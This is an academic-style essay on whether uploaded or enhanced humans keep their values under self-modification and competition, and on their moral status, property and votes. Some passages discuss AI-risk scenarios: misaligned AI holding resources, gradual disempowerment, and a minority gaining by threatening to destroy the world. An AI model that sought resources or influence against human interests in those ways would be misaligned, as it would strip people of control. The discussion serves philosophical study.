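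It's also unclear whether our goals are separate from the rest of our thinking. Chalmers notes that discussions of AI tend to assume that a mind's goals and reasoning are independent, and he doubts that this is obviously true of human minds. A man's love for his mother may consist partly of memories, partly of habits such as phoning on Sundays, and partly of his ability to tell from her voice that something is wrong. There may be no single part of his brain that contains the goal of loving her. If so, engineers couldn't keep that goal fixed while they improved his memory and perception, because changing those would change the love.

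Omohundro expected self-improving machines to make their goals explicit before modifying themselves. An uploaded person could try to list their values in the same way, but writing the list would already change some of them. Most people want to be honest and also to spare their friends' feelings, and when the two conflict, they decide case by case. A precise list would have to settle every such conflict in advance, including ones the person had never thought about.

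*Deconstructing Superintelligence* warns that a mind able to edit its own evaluators undermines the test of its continuity, and it expresses this mathematically with two operations. One updates the mind, and the other picks out the differences by which the mind recognizes its own features. If their order doesn't affect the result, the update leaves those differences alone. If the order matters, the update has interfered with them, and the mind's description of itself will usually change too. We can then say that the same mind has changed only if the update leaves some structure untouched.

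Marks on a door frame show how much a child has grown only because the frame stays the same size. Similarly, the woman with a concern of 100 might leave a firm instruction never to go below 95. If each upgrade also changed her sense of how much concern was a lot, the version at 60 might examine herself, find what felt like 100, and conclude that she had obeyed. To check properly, she would need the original's way of measuring as well as the original's number.

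This argument applies in full only to a mind that can alter every part of its standards. According to the paper, several existing self-modifying AI systems leave some parts fixed, and a person could do the same or rely on somebody else's judgment. The argument also doesn't show that the changed standards would be worse. Callard's music student, for example, also revises the standards by which she listens.

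### Whether intelligence brings values together

Drift would be less worrying if more intelligent minds tended to arrive at better values. Chalmers contrasts two views on this. David Hume held that values are independent of reason, so a mind could want anything, however intelligent and rational it was. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

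If Kant is right that rationality leads to morality, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, an explosion of intelligence should produce an explosion of morality. But people would also find it harder to pass on their current values, since more intelligent successors might reject them as irrational. Chalmers leans toward Hume's view that values are independent of intelligence, though he isn't certain. He adds that the two could be linked without more intelligence making anyone more moral.

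Forethought doubts that people would come to agree even with superintelligent advisers. It grants that better advice would remove disagreements based on factual errors or plain mistakes in reasoning. But much of today's agreement concerns goods such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. People who want as much pleasure as possible and people who want their preferences satisfied can both support hospitals. Once technology had provided all the health anyone could use, they would want different things. Social pressure also makes people agree more than they otherwise might. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, its president received a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

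People may also agree today because they haven't reflected for very long. Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place and walk 10 meters must still be close together, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimeters apart after 10 meters and about one and three-quarter miles apart after 100 miles. People who could modify themselves would have many more directions to choose from, and each might consult an AI with a different character.

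The comparison assumes nothing pulls the walkers toward the same place. Objective moral truths might, but Forethought thinks even these might not be enough. Most people might learn the truth, find it strange, and not care. Or, if believing it would make them act on it, they might prefer not to find out.

If there are no such truths, there is even less reason to expect agreement. Two people who both decide that only pleasure matters might still disagree about which experiences are most pleasant, or which kinds of brain produce pleasure most efficiently. These differences hardly affect anyone now, but they would matter a great deal to people deciding what to do with a galaxy.

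Past moral progress offers only a little hope. Forethought points out that oppressed groups won much of that progress by protesting and striking, which chickens can't do. Digital minds whose designers had made them enjoy servitude couldn't either. Enhanced people might be wise enough to notice such wrongs without complaints from the victims, but the history of reform gives little evidence that they would.

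### Human values under extreme pressure

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks human value is fragile, meaning that if a very powerful mind pursued values only slightly different from ours, the future might contain almost nothing worthwhile. A mind that lacked our dislike of boredom, for example, might fill the universe with one excellent experience, repeated forever.

Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether Yudkowsky's reasoning about AI also applies to other humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with machines that gave people wonderful experiences of things that weren't happening. If they still wanted this after reflection, they would be almost as dangerous by Yudkowsky's standard as an AI that wanted paperclips. People whose moral views agree about ordinary life can disagree completely when they take those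 views to extremes. For example, someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants as little suffering as possible will both give money to a hospital, but with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with blissful minds, while the second might remove all minds from it to prevent suffering.

Carlsmith follows this reasoning to an absurd end. Reading a book or falling in love may slightly change a person's values, so they would have to distrust their future self too, and the only safe ruler of the universe would be the person they are at this exact moment. He doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks plenty of humans would do far better with the future than a paperclip machine, and that many of the argument's assumptions are questionable. In the discussion that includes *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, some of his readers similarly argue that under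 ordinary conditions people's concerns overlap a great deal, and most people care about others for their own sake. One of them adds that if the argument made ordinary population growth look like a threat, something would be wrong with the argument.

That seems right, and it suggests that a test requiring exactly the same values is too strict, because it would count falling in love as a disaster. The woman with the hundred upgrades has a better complaint, that her successors lost a particular concern she would have fought to keep. People could reasonably protect a few such concerns and accept a lot of change elsewhere.

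Divergence is more troubling for the definition of growth, which relies on what someone would accept on reflection. If reflection can lead similar people to very different places, it might do the same to one person who reflected twice. A woman who spent a thousand years thinking about ethics might end up devoted to her family if she began with Tolstoy, and to the welfare of insects if she began with Jeremy Bentham. She might approve of every step on both routes, and each of the resulting women might think the other had gone badly wrong. There would then be no single answer to which changes her original self would accept. Many people might not want to follow their reflective selves anyway. In an example from Forethought, someone buying their partner a birthday present suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer think their partner's interests deserved special weight,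 but most people in that position would still buy the present.

Enhanced humans may therefore end up disagreeing more than people do now, even if each has changed only in ways they approved. Forethought thinks this could still turn out well if people with different values can trade. For instance, those with ordinary tastes might keep the Milky Way, while those who want as many happy lives as possible settle other galaxies. But such a trade requires each side to have something to offer and to be safe from others who would rather take it than trade for it.

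## Whether competition would wear human values away

In the example of the hundred upgrades, the woman's concern for other people disappeared because every change went in the same direction. Competition could push changes in one direction even if nobody wanted it to. Suppose two uploads sell the same kind of work, and one of them edits out her wish to spend evenings with friends. She can now work longer or charge less, so the other upload has to make the same edit or lose customers, even though both would have preferred to keep their friends.

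People have always faced competitive pressure, but a tired lawyer can't delete her wish to go home. Minds that can edit themselves could remove anything that doesn't help them compete, including leisure, attachment, reflection and perhaps consciousness. Matching superintelligent AI wouldn't end the pressure, because the AI would keep improving.

### Traits that stop paying for themselves

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala starts from a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and kept repeating this. The RNA no longer had to make protein coats or do anything else except replicate, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units of genetic code to 220. Similarly, fish in dark caves lose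 their sight over thousands of years because useless eyes waste energy.

Sotala thinks human nature also depends on constraints, and that technology will loosen them. People are distinct individuals partly because nobody can connect two brains, and they can't decide to be satisfied with everything because nobody can rewrite their desires. Sotala also borrows a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people rent software to do their arithmetic, choose their words and eventually run their lives. They cut away the parts of their brains they no longer need, until no conscious experience is left. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a possible outcome as an advanced civilization "with nobody there to benefit".

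The RNA illustrates how competition removes traits, but it is a poor guide to how much a mind would lose. Spiegelman supplied all the food and kept moving the RNA to fresh dishes, whereas a mind in a competitive economy would have to deal with rivals, customers and surprises, which might reward curiosity and some kinds of friendship. The cave fish that lost their eyes kept most of the traits that make them fish.

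The spread of farming is a closer precedent. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes how it replaced hunting and gathering. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have rejected the change if given the choice. Assadi calls a larger-scale repeat of this an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The precedent is partly reassuring, because farmers went on loving their children and telling stories. But farmers couldn't edit their brains, as people trying to match superintelligent AI might.

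### An economy of copies

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of "ems", or emulations of human brains, most of whom are poor because they are easy to copy. As long as an em earns more than its hardware costs, somebody can profit by making another, and the copying continues until wages fall to the price of the hardware. Hanson writes in *Long Views Are Competitive* that this poverty let him say a lot about ems without knowing what they want. How rich people live depends largely on their tastes, but poor people have to do whatever keeps them alive.

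Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that such an economy would favor groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. For example, a group could save a worker's state when she was most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterward. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A group could also try different teaching methods or brain alterations on thousands or millions of copies, keep the most productive and delete the rest. Emulations who cared about their own survival would try to escape this treatment. But because wages would barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest gap in productivity could leave them unable to pay for the hardware they run on.

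The market would therefore favor people with a particular view of survival, whether or not that view was true. Shulman notes that someone who shares Parfit's view might consider being deleted and replaced by last night's copy no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. People who believed this would multiply and price out those who thought deletion was death. Eventually almost everyone might agree that copying preserves what matters, but their agreement would not be evidence that it does.

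A country that banned these practices might not be safe from one that allowed them. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons so destructive that whichever strikes first destroys the other but loses 90% of its own inhabitants. For people who care about their own lives, striking would be a disaster. A society of self-sacrificing copies could replace its losses from storage, so it might be willing to strike.

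Shulman's argument is partly reassuring about value drift, however. A group can delete each copy before experience changes its loyalties, then start again from the saved state. Stable values help such a group because they let its members trust each other, so guarding against drift could be a competitive advantage as well as a disadvantage. But resetting preserves only the values in the saved state. Shulman expects strong pressure to alter workers in ways that raise productivity but risk insanity or changed values, so the groups might end up preserving values that no human ever wanted.

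Competition can also work through institutions, without anyone copying or editing a mind. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well only because they needed people's participation. If AI can do everything more cheaply, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that make money by replacing people with AI can spend it on changing laws and public opinion so that they can replace more. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone.

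People at parity would be better placed because their work would still be worth paying for. But they would keep this leverage only while they cost no more than the alternatives. To stay employable, an upload might lose all interest in her family, even if they were her main reason for wanting to keep her position.

### What has to compete

In his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith distinguishes between labor, the values that direct it, and the things valued. If parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labor, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value. The children don't have to be good at fighting. Carlsmith thinks biological human labor will be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but human values could still compete if highly capable AI worked on their behalf.

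This distinction matters for anyone choosing between matching AI and delegating to it. People who delegate can keep their values out of the competition, as the parents do. This is harder for people who compete in person, because the same mind does the work and loves the children. They have a reason to edit their tenderness if it slows the work down.

Carlsmith then supposes that engineers have learned to make AI pursue any goal they choose, and asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage. He thinks earlier writers often failed to distinguish two ways this could happen.

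In some races, everyone does worse than they would under an agreement to slow down. Countries build up huge arsenals because their rivals do, and settlers in space might waste enormous resources trying to reach each galaxy first. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these cases, since every party has a reason to want an agreement and better technology may make agreements easier to keep.

He is more worried that some values may be inherently better at winning. The strategy-stealing assumption is the opposite claim, that agents with good values can copy any competitor's methods and so have no built-in disadvantage. For example, a person trying to fill the universe with happiness and a machine trying to fill it with paperclips both need resources first, so they can behave identically until they start using them.

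Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust-like" mind, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. The paperclip machine needs the galaxy for paperclips, so it would willingly sign a treaty against such waste. But nobody can offer the locust a better deal, because it wants to burn galaxies.

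Less exotic minds could have advantages too. Carlsmith mentions rivals who are willing to lie and steal, who don't mind if their methods cause suffering, or who have no frail biological humans to protect. Some values may also be easier to persuade people to adopt. A mind that never checks whether its plan is cruel can start sooner, even if it would have been horrified to learn that the plan was cruel.

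Not caring about value drift is another advantage, because almost every safeguard against drift takes time or money. A mind that is happy for its successors to want anything at all can use that time and money for growth.

Carlsmith admits that the assumption is easy to refute because he can pick the rival. Almost any set of values would lose to some imaginable opponent, but that opponent may never exist. He also doubats that competitors can be ranked on one scale, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose on land. When an audience member pointed out that no locusts exist now and the first would be only half-locusts, he replied that there would still be a slope toward them. Such gradual change seems the more realistic danger for enhanced humans. A woman might seek money to build a hospital, find that enjoying the pursuit of money made her better at it, and after enough upgrades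 forget about the hospital.

### How fast careful minds would lose ground

A simple model gives an idea of how long this might take. Suppose some minds guard their values and others don't, and guarding makes the careful minds grow more slowly by *s* per year. If *p* is the careful minds' share of all resources, then

d*p*/d*t* = −*s* *p*(1 − *p*).

The careful share changes slowly while one group holds nearly everything and fastest when the two groups hold equal amounts. The ratio of careful to careless resources, *p*/(1 − *p*), shrinks by a factor of e^(*st*) over *t* years. For the careful share to fall from 90% to 10%, the ratio has to fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81, which takes (ln 81)/*s*, or about 4.4/*s*, years.

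| Yearly disadvantage | From 90% to 50% | From 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,200 years | 4,400 years |
| 1% | 220 years | 440 years |
| 5% | 44 years | 88 years |

People who didn't age could live through even these long periods, which would be much shorter in a faster economy. Shulman cites models in which an economy of emulations doubles every few weeks. If it doubled every month and guarding cut the growth rate by one part in a hundred, *s* would be about 8% a year, and the fall from 90% to 10% would take 53 years.

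But no economy could keep that up. Fifty-three years of monthly doubling would multiply its resources by about 10¹⁹¹, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. When growth is this fast, the outcome depends on how much growth is left. If guarding cuts the growth rate by a fraction *c*, and careless minds multiply their resources by *G* before growth ends, the ratio of careful to careless resources shrinks by a factor of *G*ᶜ. Suppose *G* is 10⁴⁰, which is more than the ratio of all starlight in the observable universe to humanity's present energy use. Careful minds that started with 90% of resources would finish with the following shares.

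| Cut in the growth rate | Careful share when growth ends |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% |
| 1% | 78% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

A small competitive disadvantage might hardly matter, while one ten times larger could be ruinous. Designers therefore have a strong reason to limit the disadvantage their safeguards cause, even if that makes the safeguards slightly less thorough.

This result assumes that everyone keeps what they already have. If property is secure, careful minds can lose most of their share without losing anything they own. Someone with a whole star to live on might not care that a neighbor had acquired a thousand. Renters would be much worse off, because richer minds could bid up the price of the hardware they rent. Even owners would have reasons to care about their share, since it could affect their influence. Some goods also stay scarce however advanced technology becomes. *Evolutionary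 Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) gives the example of being first in a contest.

Property is secure without a police force only if defense is easier than attack. Assadi suggests that some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distances in space might protect careful minds in the same way, though the islanders' protection lasted only until someone built better ships. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space warfare favors defense at about 80%, and so expected unrestrained competition with locusts to lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defense is favored, and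 their confidence plainly surprises him.

The end of growth at technological maturity could either protect human values or help wear them away. If holdings are secure by then, careful minds no longer lose out by growing more slowly. But Assadi argues that rapid technological change is part of what protects us now, because the practices that win at one level of technology don't have time to spread everywhere before the next invention changes what works. Once invention stops, selection can continue under the same conditions until the winning practices have spread. Careful minds whose property was insecure at technological maturity might therefore never get another chance.

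### Copying the competitors

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives the best-known argument that careful minds needn't lose. Suppose AI systems with bad goals control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans split into 99 groups with 1% each, and each group is as good at gaining influence as the AI systems, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI systems do. Humans would keep 99% of the influence. They could also decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

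In the selection model, this means careful minds could postpone whatever slows them down and grow as fast as everyone else, which would make *s* zero. Assadi describes a similar plan, in which groups compete hard until they are safe from rivals and only then turn to what they really value.

Postponing one's values in order to compete would work well for someone who wanted to end up with a magnificent library, but badly for a mother, who can't stop loving her children for 440 years and then start again. Many human values are about how to live in the meantime, and postponing them for long enough is much the same as losing them. A mind that behaved like a pure competitor for centuries might also come to enjoy competing.

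Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build AI that shares their goals. A small group could also gain by making threats that a majority can't usefully copy. For example, 1% of agents could threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it.

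Christiano also considers what humans would lose by spending resources on enjoying life. If AI systems with 1% of resources spend everything on gaining influence, and humans spend only a tenth of theirs on it, the AI systems might end up with about 10% of the influence. He regards this as a one-time loss, which is much less dangerous than one that compounds every year. That is right if people set aside a fixed part of their wealth for enjoyment and invest the rest as efficiently as their rivals, but wrong if their enjoyment slows the growth of everything they own.

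Christiano's most useful point, at the end of his essay, is that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority's methods, because it can stop the minority from using them.

### Guarantees for those who grow slowly

A majority could also pay for slow growth. Christiano mentions taxing savers, and the selection model shows how little tax might be enough. Suppose careless minds hand over a fraction τ of their resources each year to the careful ones. The equation becomes

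d*p*/d*t* = (1 − *p*)(τ − *s* *p*),

and if τ is smaller than *s*, the careful share settles at τ/*s*. With a disadvantage of 1% a year, a levy of 0.1% would keep the careful minds at a tenth of all resources indefinitely, and a levy of 0.5% would keep them at half.

This would be a cheap way to protect the minds Nesov worries about, who want to grow up at their own pace. It would be hard to decide who qualified, since any mind could claim to be guarding its values. A simpler rule would be to pay every mind that had grown slowly, whatever its reason. Enforcement would be harder, because the payers would be the fastest-growing minds in existence, and those at the edge of settled space could leave with their money. A one-time grant of resources would avoid the yearly collection, but the recipients would still need someone or something to stop others from taking those resources.

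### Competition as a source of human values

Some writers think the worry rests on a mistaken picture of competition. Natural selection was ruthlessly competitive, and it produced creatures who love their children and help their friends. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk, argues that competition favors such traits because individuals who cooperate can beat those who fight alone. Affection holds allies together, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has displaced the rest. When one species becomes common, the others gain by specializing against it, and its advantage shrinks.

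If minds worked like that, *s* would not stay constant. Careless minds might do well while most of their trading partners were trustworthy, then do worse as they became common and minds could no longer rely on each other. Careful minds would then be in demand because others could trust them to still keep their promises next year, and their share would settle at some level above zero.

According to the talk, this requires agents to have roughly equal power, remember how others have treated them, and have something to gain from trade. They must also be too limited to work out the best moment to betray each other. A person who can't calculate that moment does better to follow a rule against stealing, but a superintelligence might calculate it every time. It might still cooperate, perhaps always, without valuing honesty. If minds could read each other perfectly, cheating would be impossible,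 and the feelings that evolved to deter it might fade because they were no longer needed.

The condition about power is awkward for people who want to reach parity. Uploads who match the best AI systems would be worth having as allies, so competition might preserve their friendships with one another, but their relatives who had stayed biological would have nothing to offer. Carlsmith similarly doubts that the incentive to cooperate would make anyone kind to the weak. Competition gives the woman with the hundred upgrades no reason to keep her concern for unenhanced people, which is what she most wanted to preserve.

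One response is to include more people. The talk suggests brain–computer interfaces that would let humans share thoughts as directly as AI systems may be able to. *Embracing competitive developments* (Koene, 2011) similarly argues that because competition is universal, human minds should move off biology. Such changes would give more people something to bargain with. But Koene also says that a thinking being in such a world most needs a consistent system of rewards aimed at survival. A being with that system sounds uncomfortably like a mild version of the mind Carlsmith fears.

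Others doubt that the future will be Darwinian. *The Selfish Machine* argues that the more intelligent agents direct an evolutionary process, the less it resembles natural selection. AI development is closer to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can choose traits such as docility. Enhanced people could likewise select for kindness in themselves. This is a good objection to the claim that selection must produce selfishness, but breeders compete too, and a dairy farmer who loves her cows may still have to choose the ones that give the most milk to stay in business.

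The number of competitors may also matter. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk by Liam Patell, who used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition between states can sometimes settle into a pattern that preserves their citizens' welfare, for instance when there are only two states. If this also holds for superintelligent minds, a few large blocs might be safer for human values than billions of independent competitors, although a tyrant would then face fewer obstacles.

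### What a world of power-seekers might contain

How much anyone should sacrifice to prevent unlimited competition depends partly on how bad it would be. Carlsmith thinks critics of such competition may be underrating the locusts, and he came to regret the name. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. If any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. It might also be varied, with new strategies replacing old ones as in an ecosystem, and so less monotonous than a universe of paperclips.

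He is less hopeful about the other things people value. Minds that got what they wanted might feel pleasure, but he finds that harder to believe. He disputes the view that whatever works well is beautiful, since he doesn't think missiles are that beautiful. Wars would also continue. Carlsmith compares the result to nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling.

His general reason for pessimism is that when something powerful pushes toward one goal, anything that merely tends to accompany the goal will eventually stop accompanying it. Joy may help people work now, but if some joyless arrangement worked slightly better, competition would lead to it. This argument seems strong for traits that are easy to replace and weak for traits that have no substitute. Nobody knows which kind consciousness is, and that uncertainty alone is a good reason not to try the experiment.

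### The price of control

Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defense. If the absence of all three would lead to an evolutionary future, the chance of that future is at least the chance that none of them appears. For example, if each has a 50% chance of failing to appear, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least one in eight.

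Cooperation without a ruler is the most attractive of the three, and it has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, ended overfishing by limiting licenses, dividing the water into numbered spots and moving one spot along each day. They checked on each other, so they needed no outside authority. But they all wanted there to be fish the next year, and the same method should stop a competitive race only if all parties want it to stop and none of them enjoys it.

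To stop such a mind, others would have to prevent people from creating it or keep it from growing. Carlsmith lists limits on reproduction, on settling space, on technology and on military power, and compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Carlsmith stresses that these measures are frightening. Supporters usually imagine the best version of such a system, but they might get a totalitarian one. Even a well-meaning authority could become comfortable, incompetent and hostile to anyone with a new idea, like an old guild or monopoly.

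Emulations would make such an authority far more capable than any past government. Shulman points out that a state could staff its police with copies of one loyal officer, assign one to every resident, and reset them regularly so that none ever changed their mind. It could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to enforce a permanent tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state might never fall, because it would have no freer neighbors for comparison and no rivals to take advantage if it stagnated.

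The danger of tyranny depends a good deal on what the authority has to control. To stop people from *wanting* power for its own sake, it would have to read everyone's mind and approve every upgrade. If it only had to stop them from burning galaxies or seizing their neighbors' hardware, it could watch what they did, as governments do when they enforce ordinary laws. Rules about conduct would leave people free to become strange, which many enhanced people would want. These rules wouldn't stop a slow drift toward loving power, but they would make that drift less rewarding and less harmful to everyone else.

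Sotala expects every attempt at control to fail. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locust-like values, despite the risks. His conclusion seems right if the restraints can be narrow, and narrow restraints have the best chance if people agree on them early. If careful minds began with 90% of all resources but had a disadvantage of 1% a year, they would lose their majority after about 220 years, and with it the power to impose limits without others' consent.

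## Whether rights, property and votes carry over to the transformed person

An early agreement to restrain competition would have to specify whom it protects. Someone who had uploaded and then upgraded many times might ask it for several things. They might want others to take their suffering seriously, or to keep the savings they had before, or to sit on a council as a representative of humanity. These requests raise separate questions:

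- **Moral status:** does this being matter? A being has moral status, as *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) defines it, if its interests matter morally for its own sake.
- **Entitlement:** does it hold what the earlier human held?
- **Representation:** may it speak for humans who did not change?

Whether someone matters morally, what they own, which political rights they hold and whom they can represent are separate questions. A stranger's baby matters as much as yours but has no claim to your house. A company can own a house, though few people think a company matters for its own sake. Someone who emigrates may keep a farm in their old country but lose the right to stand for its parliament. A lawyer can speak for a child without having any claim to the child's money. Likewise, DigiDave, the computer copy of the still-living BioDave, could matter exactly as much as BioDave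 without owning his car.

### Whether enhancement can raise moral status

Most people think that all adults matter equally, however clever they are. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that enhancement would not change this. In his account, which Agar (2012) examines in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, personhood is a threshold. A person is a being that can act for reasons, hold others to account and answer to them in turn. Having more of this capacity makes no moral difference, so a judge who reasons better than the people she sentences doesn't matter more than they do. Engineers could therefore raise a sheep's moral status by giving it a human's mental powers, but a person who became a thousand times more rational would have the same status as before.

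Existing people may have equal moral status only because they don't differ very much. Agar compares personhood to a class in a language school. Students in the intermediate Spanish class can differ a good deal and still belong there, but one who improved enough would move to the advanced class. He calls this a weak threshold, drawing on a distinction made by the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Similarly, differences within the human range might not affect moral status, while much larger ones might raise it.

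A second threshold would be odd for someone who upgraded gradually, since one upgrade out of a hundred would suddenly make them matter more than their neighbors. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* discusses the objection that a being just above any such line hardly differs from one just below it. But that objection applies equally to Buchanan's line between persons and animals, so he can't use it against a higher one.

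Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons", whose mental powers exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He points out that most people don't believe human life is absolutely inviolable. Suppose killing one innocent person is permissible only if nothing else would save about a thousand others from murder. McMahan thinks it plausible that saving 900 or 950 supra-persons could justify killing an ordinary person, and that it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing a supra-person.

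These numbers don't reflect moral status alone, because McMahan also supposes that supra-persons live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being. Saving one would then preserve more well-being, even if she mattered no more than anyone else. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) distinguish "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, from "super-patients", which have higher moral status. A super-patient's interests count for more than a human's even when they are no stronger.

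Uploads could easily be super-beneficiaries. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, 120 times as much life. In a shortage, unenhanced people could therefore have the weaker claim to resources, even if Buchanan is right that nobody has a higher status than they do.

McMahan suspects Buchanan is right about merely improving people's existing abilities. But self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons developed out of capacities found in animals, and further enhancement might likewise produce something new. For example, supra-persons might feel another person's experiences directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. McMahan admits that such speculations prove nothing, but he finds it "too congenial to be true" that we would rank above every animal and equal to any superior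 being.

Buchanan asks why nobody can describe what it would take to have a higher moral status, if there is one. Agar answers that if the status depends on a kind of reasoning, anyone who really understood that reasoning could do it, and would already have the status. He thinks we should defer on this to more intelligent beings, provided they are sincere, as a middling mathematics student defers to a better one. But unlike the better student, these beings would be ruling on their own privileges. Their sincerity would not be enough of a safeguard, since many slaveholders sincerely believed that nature had made them superior.

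Agar concludes that we should avoid creating beings of higher status, because their needs would take precedence over ours and we have no obligation to create those needs. This is a better argument against building such a being from nothing than against letting someone upgrade, because the person who upgrades already exists and has needs.

In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) also rejects Buchanan's argument, but he is less worried about the result. He argues that enhancement might leave ordinary people with less immunity to permissible harm without making the overall distribution of that immunity any worse. Even if so, that wouldn't console the people who had lost some of theirs. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* takes the opposite view of status, that radically enhanced beings would have a lower moral status than we do because they would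 be less vulnerable. An upload with backups would certainly need less protection from accidents, but that wouldn't make it matter less, just as a rich man matters no less than a poor man because he needs less help.

People may have to act without knowing whether a transformed person has a higher moral status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* considers a rescuer who can save either a human or a cognitively superior "post-human", whose status may be higher or the same. It argues that the rescuer should save the post-human, because saving the human might be wrong and saving the post-human can't be. If everyone reasoned like this, possibly having a higher status would bring most of the advantages of actually having it, and ordinary people would always lose out, even if their status were equal. Tossing a coin seems fairer. An upload might even have a lower status than a human, since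 it might have no experiences at all, in which case a rescuer who chose it would have let someone die to save a machine.

Unenhanced people could lose their say in politics even if enhanced people had no higher moral status. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) observes that adults run political institutions that children can't take part in, and that most people think this is permissible, though children matter as much as adults. He suggests that superenhanced beings might similarly have a right to introduce institutions too sophisticated for the rest of us. But unlike most children, who grow up and get the vote, unenhanced people would be excluded for life, and they would lose a say they already had. That seems a good reason to require the new institutions to include them, even if this makes the institutions less efficient.

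### Keeping the house and the debts

Equal moral status doesn't determine who owns what. Shulman and Bostrom propose that beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of, or only in how they came into existence. A faithful upload of Dave would therefore matter as much as Dave. A faithful upload of a stranger would matter just as much, but it would have no claim to Dave's house.

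Ownership depends on history, so it matters whether an upload is the same person who acquired the property. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that a human can survive as a brain emulation, much as people survive a coma. Coma patients keep their property, and on this view uploads would too. Someone who thinks that uploading kills the person would give the property to the heirs, who would have a financial interest in agreeing. Lawmakers could avoid some of this dispute by letting people sign their property over to their uploads in advance. The gift would be valid whether the upload was the same person or a new one, as long as the law allowed uploads to own property.

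A transformed person who keeps their property should also keep their debts and their liability for past crimes. Otherwise people could upload to escape their debts, and a murderer could claim that the guilty person had died during the upload. Bostrom and Shulman note that the law already holds people responsible for what they did long ago, and they suggest that closely related copies might share both rights and responsibilities.

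Other entitlements rely on assumptions about human lives. Suppose a pension pays $20,000 a year until death, and the fund earns 2% a year after inflation. Paying it for 20 years takes about $327,000 at the start, while paying it forever takes $1 million. The fund could reasonably refuse to triple its costs because a customer had stopped aging, even if the customer was clearly the same person. A surgeon's license depends on skill, so a medical board might want to test her again after an upgrade. A marriage depends on both people, and the other spouse may not want to stay married to someone who has become a computer.

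### One past and a thousand votes

Copying breaks the ordinary rules even if everyone agrees that each copy matters and has survived. Suppose a mother leaves her estate in equal shares to her two sons, and one of them has made nine copies of himself. If each copy counts as a son, there are eleven heirs, and the copier's side gets ten-elevenths of the estate instead of half. Many wills already handle a similar situation. If a son dies before his mother, they divide his share among his children and leave the other shares unchanged. If courts likewise treated the copier and his copies as one branch of the family, they would split half the estate, getting 5% each, and a son would have no reason to copy himself to increase his side's inheritance.

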